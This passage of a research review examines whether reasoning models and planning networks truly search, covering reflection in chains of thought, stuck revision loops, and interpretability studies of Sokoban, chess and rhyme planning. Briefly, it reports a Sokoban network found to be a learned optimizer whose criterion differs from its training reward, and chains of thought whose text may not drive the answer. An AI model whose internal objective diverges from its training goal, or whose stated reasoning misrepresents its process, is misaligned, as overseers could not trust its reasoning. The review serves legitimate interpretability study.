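Confirming an answer is also evaluation, and a careful checker confirms most of what it sees if most of it is right. Suppose 85 of 100 first answers are correct, and each chain then reflects four times. An ideal checker would confirm every right answer and repair every wrong one on the first reflection, then confirm the repaired answer on the other three. 96% of its reflections would be confirmations, so a high share of confirmations can't show that reflection is useless.

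The small rise in accuracy is stronger evidence. An ideal checker would add 15 points in this example. If a model's first answer is right 75% of the time, a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points corrects, on net, only 6% to 14% of the wrong answers. The models had room to improve on the AIME problems, where the accuracy of a single answer ranged from 30% to 80%. They also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is a poor use of effort if the purpose is to find mistakes.

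Reflections may still be useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on chains cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The models trained on the longest versions were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

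This method misses any search that ends before the first full answer. In the worked Countdown example, the chain contains several abandoned partial sums before it reaches a solution, and the method would count none of them as reflection. On harder problems, a larger share of the chain came before the first answer.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, looked at the middle of chains. They used GPT-5 to separate "rechecks", which verify an earlier result, from "rethinks", which revise the strategy or try another approach. In Qwen3-8B's chains, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and about 85% to 95% of these confirmed what the model had already written. When they suppressed rechecks that past experience suggested were unnecessary, the chains became up to 20% shorter and accuracy stayed about the same.

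Liu, Shen and colleagues got a similar result by blocking the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability (*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, 2025). This shortened chains by 8% to 19% while roughly preserving accuracy. Both groups removed only some of the reflections. Long and colleagues kept the rethinks, which are the steps most likely to contain a search because they introduce alternatives.

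Changing strategy partway through a chain doesn't reliably help either. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, collected more than a million chains from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models at different stages of reinforcement learning. The tasks were cryptic crosswords, mathematics and a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o labeled about 6.3% of the chains as containing a change of strategy. These chains were typically less accurate than the others, and changes of strategy didn't become more common during training.

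Changing strategy could still be useful in these chains, since a model may do so mainly when it is already failing. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and almost never solved the sliding-block puzzles. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro prompted a model to reconsider answers it was uncertain about, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points. That gain alone doesn't show whether the model used its first attempt or only benefited from having a second.

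### Reflection compared with a second try

One experiment comes closer to the retry baseline. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychology test. Each question needed an obvious wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy an existing test. Three language models judged the questions. The model that wrote the rejected questions then explained why they had failed, wrote advice for itself and tried again.

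After reflection, the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Much of this rise could have come from retrying alone. Fresh attempts at the rejected questions, with the same 23% chance of success, would have raised the share to about 41%, though the true figure would be somewhat lower because some models failed more than others. In 97 of 120 cases, the second attempt failed in the same way as the first.

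Weatherhead and colleagues also had the models replace rejected questions without written advice. Of the replacements that failed, 89% repeated the original kind of failure, compared with about 84% when the models had advice. The models' explanations therefore did little to prevent repeated mistakes, even though the judges had told them which questions were wrong. Performance might be better on problems with a single right answer, where a failure often gives more precise information about what to change.

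### Wandering through the options

A chain that enumerates has to keep track of what it has tried. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that reasoning models do this badly. They call an exploration systematic if it makes only legal moves, reaches a solution, and contains no unnecessary steps.

There were many violations in chains for the 24 game, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one chain kept repeating 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it reached 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another alternated between two expressions until its token budget ran out. When asked at the end to list what it had tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed only a small part.

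Such lapses may not show up on easy problems. Lu and colleagues consider a tree of $d$ yes-or-no decisions with $m$ solutions among its endpoints. If $q$ is the probability that the model keeps a branch it needs at each decision, its chance of finding at least one solution is

$$1-\left(1-q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With $q=0.9$ and 50 solutions, this probability is practically 100% at depth 10, 99.9% at depth 20, and 25% at depth 50. A benchmark of shallow problems would therefore make the model look thorough. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but solutions in the same part of the tree share branches, so the real decline could begin at a shallower depth.

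Lu and colleagues measured thoroughness directly by asking six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. All six, including o3 and DeepSeek R1, found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. The task tests enumeration well because every omission is visible. But it also tests how long a model can keep accurate records, so a model that does badly might still search competently when it needs only one solution.

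Their definition is also stricter than ordinary usage. A retrying chain fails it as soon as it repeats an attempt, and an exhaustive search fails it if time runs out before it reaches a solution. A "wandering" chain can therefore still be searching internally, but with poor memory. Such a search does only slightly better than retrying, and can do worse if it loops.

### Whether the written text affects the answer

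All of this evidence comes from reading chains, and a passage that reads like a correction may have had no influence on the answer. Several papers from 2026 test this by changing the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) alters one step in a chain, removes everything after it, and has the model continue from there. If the chain matters, the altered step should affect the answer. The paper finds that the chain's influence depends on the difficulty of the task, and that a chain can predict the answer without reliably controlling it.

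If the answer stays the same in this test, the model may have ignored the altered step or corrected it. A correction would be a possible sign of search, so the continuation must also be checked to see whether the model returns to the altered step.

A changed answer is ambiguous too. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models often repeat whatever answer appears last in a chain, even if the reasoning contradicts it. In one test, the researchers took 147 chains in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had correctly solved grade-school problems and replaced each final answer with a wrong one. The model then gave the wrong answer 69% of the time, although the correct reasoning was still in the chain. An experiment that changes both a reflection and its final answer may therefore measure only copying. This model is very small, and a larger one might repeat the wrong answer less often.

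Another way to measure influence is to estimate how much each step changes the chance of the model's final answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) does this and finds that models are rarely committed to a wrong answer from the start, with rates of 1% to 3% of wrong responses from ordinary models and 12.4% from a reasoning model. In most cases, then, something that happened during the chain led to the wrong answer. The reasoning model approached its wrong answers gradually more than twice as often as it jumped to them. A gradual approach could come from a long derivation with a small error in it, so it isn't particular evidence that the model compared alternatives.

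When a hint in the prompt gave away an answer, most of the steps had no measurable effect, including those that mentioned the hint. So whether text that looks like deliberation has an effect can depend on the setting.

*AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, separates finding a better line of reasoning from using it. In one of its examples, a model writes that it is changing direction but gets no closer to the solution. In another, a model reaches a better line of reasoning but fails to keep it. An accuracy score would count both as failures, but they differ as evidence about search, because the second model generated a good candidate and then failed to choose it.

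### Revision loops that get stuck

Revising can work worse than retrying if the model keeps returning to its earlier answers. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, by Joseph Rance and colleagues, studies this in three kinds of revision loop, where a program repeatedly asks a model to improve its answers. In the first, the model summarizes its work and answers again with the summary in view. In the second, it criticizes its answer and revises it. In the third, the program keeps 12 answers at a time, and the model reads several of them before writing each new one.

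Rance and colleagues call a set of states $A$ an attractor if a loop that enters it is unlikely to leave. A state $S_i$ is the answer or answers that the loop holds after round $i$. For some small $\epsilon_0$, every state $s$ in $A$ has to satisfy

$$P(S_{i+1}\notin A\mid S_i=s)<\epsilon_0$$

States near the attractor must also tend to lead into it. To find attractors, the researchers grouped answers with similar meanings and estimated how often the loop moved between groups.

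Rance and colleagues tested the three loops with three models on three sets of mathematics problems and games. On average, 53.8% of the runs had entered an attractor within the first four states, though the share ranged from 23% to 89% across the 27 combinations. An attractor does no harm if it contains the right answer. But when two runs on the same question both ended in attractors, 15.4% of the time one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other didn't. They estimate that escaping from attractors with only wrong answers could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points.

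A chain that only retries has the same chance of success on every attempt, whereas a loop stuck on a wrong answer has almost none. This may be why loops that used only GPT OSS 120B, the strongest of the three models, couldn't consistently solve more problems than parallel sampling. The distilled R1 model in Wu's experiments also behaved as if it were stuck, since it almost never changed its answer after a "Wait".

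*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* switches between models to keep runs from getting trapped. For each call, the program picks one of the three models at random, on the theory that an answer that traps one may not trap another. Switching lowered the share of runs trapped within four states by 21.2 percentage points on average. The loops then had higher coverage in almost every case than a parallel baseline with 60 answers from the same mix of models.

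This is some of the best evidence that revision can do more than just retry. Revision and the parallel baseline used the same models and the same number of attempts, so revision's advantage must have come from building on earlier answers. The parallel baseline got two thirds of its answers from the weaker models, but Rance and colleagues report similar results with several other baselines, including one matched by cost.

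Higher coverage didn't always mean higher accuracy. Coverage counts a correct answer even if the loop later abandons it, and switching models made the loops more likely to abandon both correct and wrong answers. Simple mixing gave lower final accuracy than the strongest model alone. A version that balanced the mix's exploration against the strongest model's ability to keep correct answers raised the third loop's accuracy by 2.2 points on one benchmark and 2.3 on another.

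These were also loops of separate prompts, not single chains from a model trained to reason at length. The program decided when the model should criticize, summarize or start a new round, and the experiments didn't include frontier models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for chains that end with the right answer, so a trained model's chains might get stuck less often. In a mixed loop, if Gemma 3 moves away from a wrong answer and GPT OSS then solves the problem, the search was carried out by both models and the program that switched between them.

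## Checking behavioural evidence against the network's internals

Changing the text of a chain of thought can't reveal what happens in the activations. The most thorough check of a gain from extra computation against a network's internals comes from work on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In 2019, Guez and colleagues treated the gain as a sign of planning, and other researchers later looked for a plan inside the same kind of network.

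### The Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player has to push every box on a grid onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

The network, DRC(3,3), has only 1.29 million parameters. Its memory holds a set of numbers for every square of the grid. Before each move it runs through its three layers three times, and the memory carries over to the next move. It learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a small penalty for each step. Its designers gave it no search procedure and no model of the rules.

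A "thinking step" feeds the network the same position again and discards the move it outputs, so only the network's memory changes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six thinking steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels with longer solutions benefited more. On levels that the network solved only with the six steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without those steps.

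The network also gains time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to take six thinking steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

### Reading the plan and changing it

To look for a plan, researchers train probes, simple classifiers that read the activations. One probe predicts, for every square, which way the agent will next push a box off it, or that it never will. Together, the predictions trace a route for each box. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When the agent began to walk in a circle, the plan was worse than usual, and it improved faster during the circle than at other times.

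*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, tracks the agent's plan during the thinking steps. Five steps give the network 15 extra runs through its layers, and over these runs the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions increasingly well.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so both groups also changed the activations. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way round. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the required direction to the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. With patterns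 from untrained probes, the figures were 28% to 34% for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

On harder, standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the predicted direction of a box and got the matching action 49% of the time. Some of the failed changes would have ruined the level. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

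So a behavioural gain pointed to a mechanism that researchers later found. The likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often the gain occurs without the mechanism, and there is some evidence on this. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The copies benefited reliably from thinking steps only once probes could read the plan well. This evidence is limited because the benefit and the probes' accuracy could both rise as a network gets better at the game, and all the copies came from the same training run.

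### Whether the network compares routes

A network can hold a plan without having compared it with another. Taufeeque and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024 and concluded, with low confidence, that the network they studied didn't search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value. They had found no representation of a plan's value, and the number of thinking steps a level needed didn't track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

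Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the same network and found more than the probes had. Certain parts of the memory, which they call path channels, store future moves directly. The network builds a route in four stages:

1. It marks possible pushes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small filters extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
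3. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it, so that an alternative can grow.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The third and fourth stages look like evaluation and choice, and the researchers tested both by intervening in the network. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. After the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. In another level, the network followed a dead end, erased it and found the right way. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change kept a failing segment from fading in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves and 49% for channels that store imminent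 ones.

So the network grows competing pieces of routes and selects among them, rather than only refining a single plan. This counts as internal search under the definition used here, although the network doesn't list complete plans and score each one.

The researchers also worked out what the selection favors. They wrote two partial routes to the same target into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with a two-square gap. The network chose the longer route. When they widened the gap in that route to three squares, it chose the shorter one. Short routes usually win in ordinary play because they are finished first, but the network does not seem to favor them directly for being short, even though training penalized every step.

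Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimizer of the kind that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Its criterion differs from the training reward, though harmlessly here. It is less clear whether the network represents an objective explicitly, as Hubinger's strict definition requires, because its preference for short routes comes from how quickly they grow. The account also doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square can sometimes change which plan the network follows.

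Even here, the gain from thinking steps is ambiguous. The filters extend a route one square at a time, so a distant target needs many runs through the layers even if only one route is possible. Some of the 4.7% could come from this serial work and some from erasing bad routes and choosing better ones.

The lack of a gain can also mislead. In a zigzag corridor on a 16-by-16 grid, the network failed however many thinking steps it had, because the plan faded as it grew longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzags on grids of up to 25 by 25. The network already had the planning mechanism, but its signal was too weak for the distance.

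### Look-ahead in a single forward pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines tree search with a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network takes one position and returns a probability for every legal move after a single forward pass through 15 layers. Playing this way, it has a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

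The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. Its main method was activation patching, which means running the network on a puzzle but replacing the activations at one square and layer with those from a slightly altered position. If the answer changes, the replaced activations carried information that the network needed.

The square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply mattered unusually often. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square outside the few the researchers expected to matter would, on average, reduce 50% only to about 37%. A probe identified the future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialized network.

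An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between positions, which in this network are squares on the board. One head often carries information from the square of the future move back to the square of the first move, where it can affect the immediate decision. Cutting this link alone substantially lowered the odds of the right move in more than 10% of the puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves about equal chances. Patching the landing square of a later move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as one would expect if the network compared the two lines. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the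 seventh, counting both players' moves, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

The network runs the same 15 layers on every position, so it can't use more computation on a difficult one. It can therefore look ahead without showing any gain from longer reasoning, and a test that relied on such gains would miss this. Look-ahead alone isn't search, since a network could follow one promising line without evaluating any other. Cruz's results make it plausible that the chess network compares lines, but the evidence is weaker than in Sokoban, where researchers found the connections that determine the choice.

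### Picking the best candidate from a list

An informal experiment tested a very simple kind of search in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two long-superseded OpenAI models. The model had to pick the option with the highest value from a list. Each option consisted of some digits and a number indicating which digit was its value. For example, option A might be the third digit of 3, 2, 1; option B the first digit of 2, 1, 3; and option C the second digit of 2, 3, 1. The values are 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is C.

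There were three conditions:

- **Written search:** the model explained its reasoning before answering.
- **Search spread over the list:** the instructions came first, then the list, and the model answered with one letter. It could compute each value while processing that option.
- **Search from memory:** the list came first, then the instructions, and the model again answered with one letter. It had only the last few tokens in which to compute and compare the values.

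GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo both did best when they wrote out their reasoning, and neither could search from memory. Without writing, GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instructions came first, and GPT-3.5-turbo had none.

The experimenter suggested why the third condition might be hard for transformers. Each layer's weights run only once at a single token position, so scoring ten options there in parallel would require ten copies of the scoring circuit in the weights. If each option is scored at its own position, the same weights can score all ten, and a later token only has to compare the results. This agrees with the earlier point that low opaque serial depth still allows a wide, shallow search.

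The experiment gives only weak support for that argument, partly because the experimenter ran it and wrote it up in a day, without much work on the prompts. More importantly, with the instructions last, GPT-4-turbo found it nearly as hard to compute the value of a single option as to compare options, so it may have failed at reading off a digit and never reached the comparison. Another experimenter found that putting the instructions first also helped GPT-3.5-turbo to apply a permutation repeatedly. That is a lookup task with no options to compare, so the order of the prompt affects more than search.

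Later work on a larger open model found a mechanism that fits the second condition better. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studies how Llama-70B picks out the items on a list that meet a criterion, such as being a fruit. Some attention heads in its middle layers encode the criterion, usually at the token where the model has to answer, and match it against information stored at each item. The researchers could copy the encoded criterion into another prompt, where it selected items from a different list, even one in another language. This is good evidence that the network applies a criterion to candidates in its activations. But the candidates are already in the prompt, and filtering items by a yes-or-no criterion is simpler than generating options and finding the best.

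### Planning a rhyme

Most interpretability work on planning in language models uses rhyming verse. After the first line of a couplet, a model can choose a rhyme word in advance and write the second line towards it, or wait until the end of the second line and find a word that fits.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarizes the best-known experiment, in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." At the line break that followed, features (patterns of activation that stand for particular concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing these features and inserting one for "green" changed the ending of the next line only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an inserted word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for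 planned words in only about half of the poems.

Two candidate words were active at once, so this is more than foresight about a single word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* points out that suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the output, so the feature had a causal effect. But neither result shows that the model scored the two words and chose the better one. Both words could be active simply because they rhyme with "grab it".

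Results from open models are mixed. *What's the plan?* reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It separates forward planning, in which the model represents the coming rhyme, from backward planning, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests backward planning by changing the rhyme features and checking whether the words before the rhyme change. They changed more than random sampling would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

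Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can be misleading by itself. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions, though this result comes from only five pairs of prompts. In all the other models, the effect was close to zero and the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line, so those models were not using the rhyme information at the line break.

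Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Inserting a rhyme word's feature at the line break usually made that word the first word of the next line and did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation, because these models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

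These studies give evidence that some language models plan, but the evidence concerns a word or two in a line of verse. Unlike the Sokoban studies, they don't connect the plan to a gain from longer reasoning.

### Interventions that would identify search

A stronger test would change one part of the supposed search and check whether the model's choice changes accordingly. There are three obvious parts to change.

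| Intervention | Expected result if the model searches | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the leading candidate | The runner-up wins | Patching one line of play in chess often favors the other |
| Corrupt a candidate's evaluation | The choice follows the false evaluation | The Sokoban network plans a route through a wall |
| Change the criterion | The best candidate under the new criterion wins | Llama-70B filters a list by a condition copied from another prompt |

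In the list example above, C is worth 3, B is worth 2 and A is worth 1. If someone removes C, a model that searches should pick B. If someone leaves C in the list but replaces the activations that carry its value with those of an option worth 1, the model should again pick B. If the task changes from finding the highest value to finding the lowest, it should pick A.

Passing one of these tests may not be enough. A model that always picks the last option would choose C at first and B after C is removed, as a model that searches would. It would fail the other two tests, because it would still pick C. The new choice also has to be the predicted one, because a damaged network may change its answer for many reasons. Random interventions of similar strength are therefore a necessary control, as in the experiments of Bush and colleagues.

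To connect search to a gain, an experimenter would have to combine such an intervention with a change in the amount of computation. Let $G$ be the normal gain from extra steps and $G_{\text{off}}$ the gain after the experimenter has disabled the comparison between candidates. The share of the gain that depends on comparison is then

$$\frac{G-G_{\text{off}}}{G}$$

Suppose thinking steps normally raise a Sokoban network's success rate from 60% to 65%, but only from 50% to 51% after researchers disable the connections that let competing routes suppress each other. Four fifths of the gain would then depend on this competition. As a control, researchers would disable other connections until the success rate without thinking steps also fell to 50%. If thinking steps still added about five points, general damage to the network could not explain the smaller gain in the first experiment.

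With a written chain, the experimenter could make similar changes, for instance by deleting a candidate, altering the score the model gave it, or rewording the goal. The experimenter should leave the chain's last answer unchanged, because models often copy it. If the model then switches to the candidate that now has the best score, and does so more often when it has more room to reason, comparing candidates is probably producing at least part of the gain.
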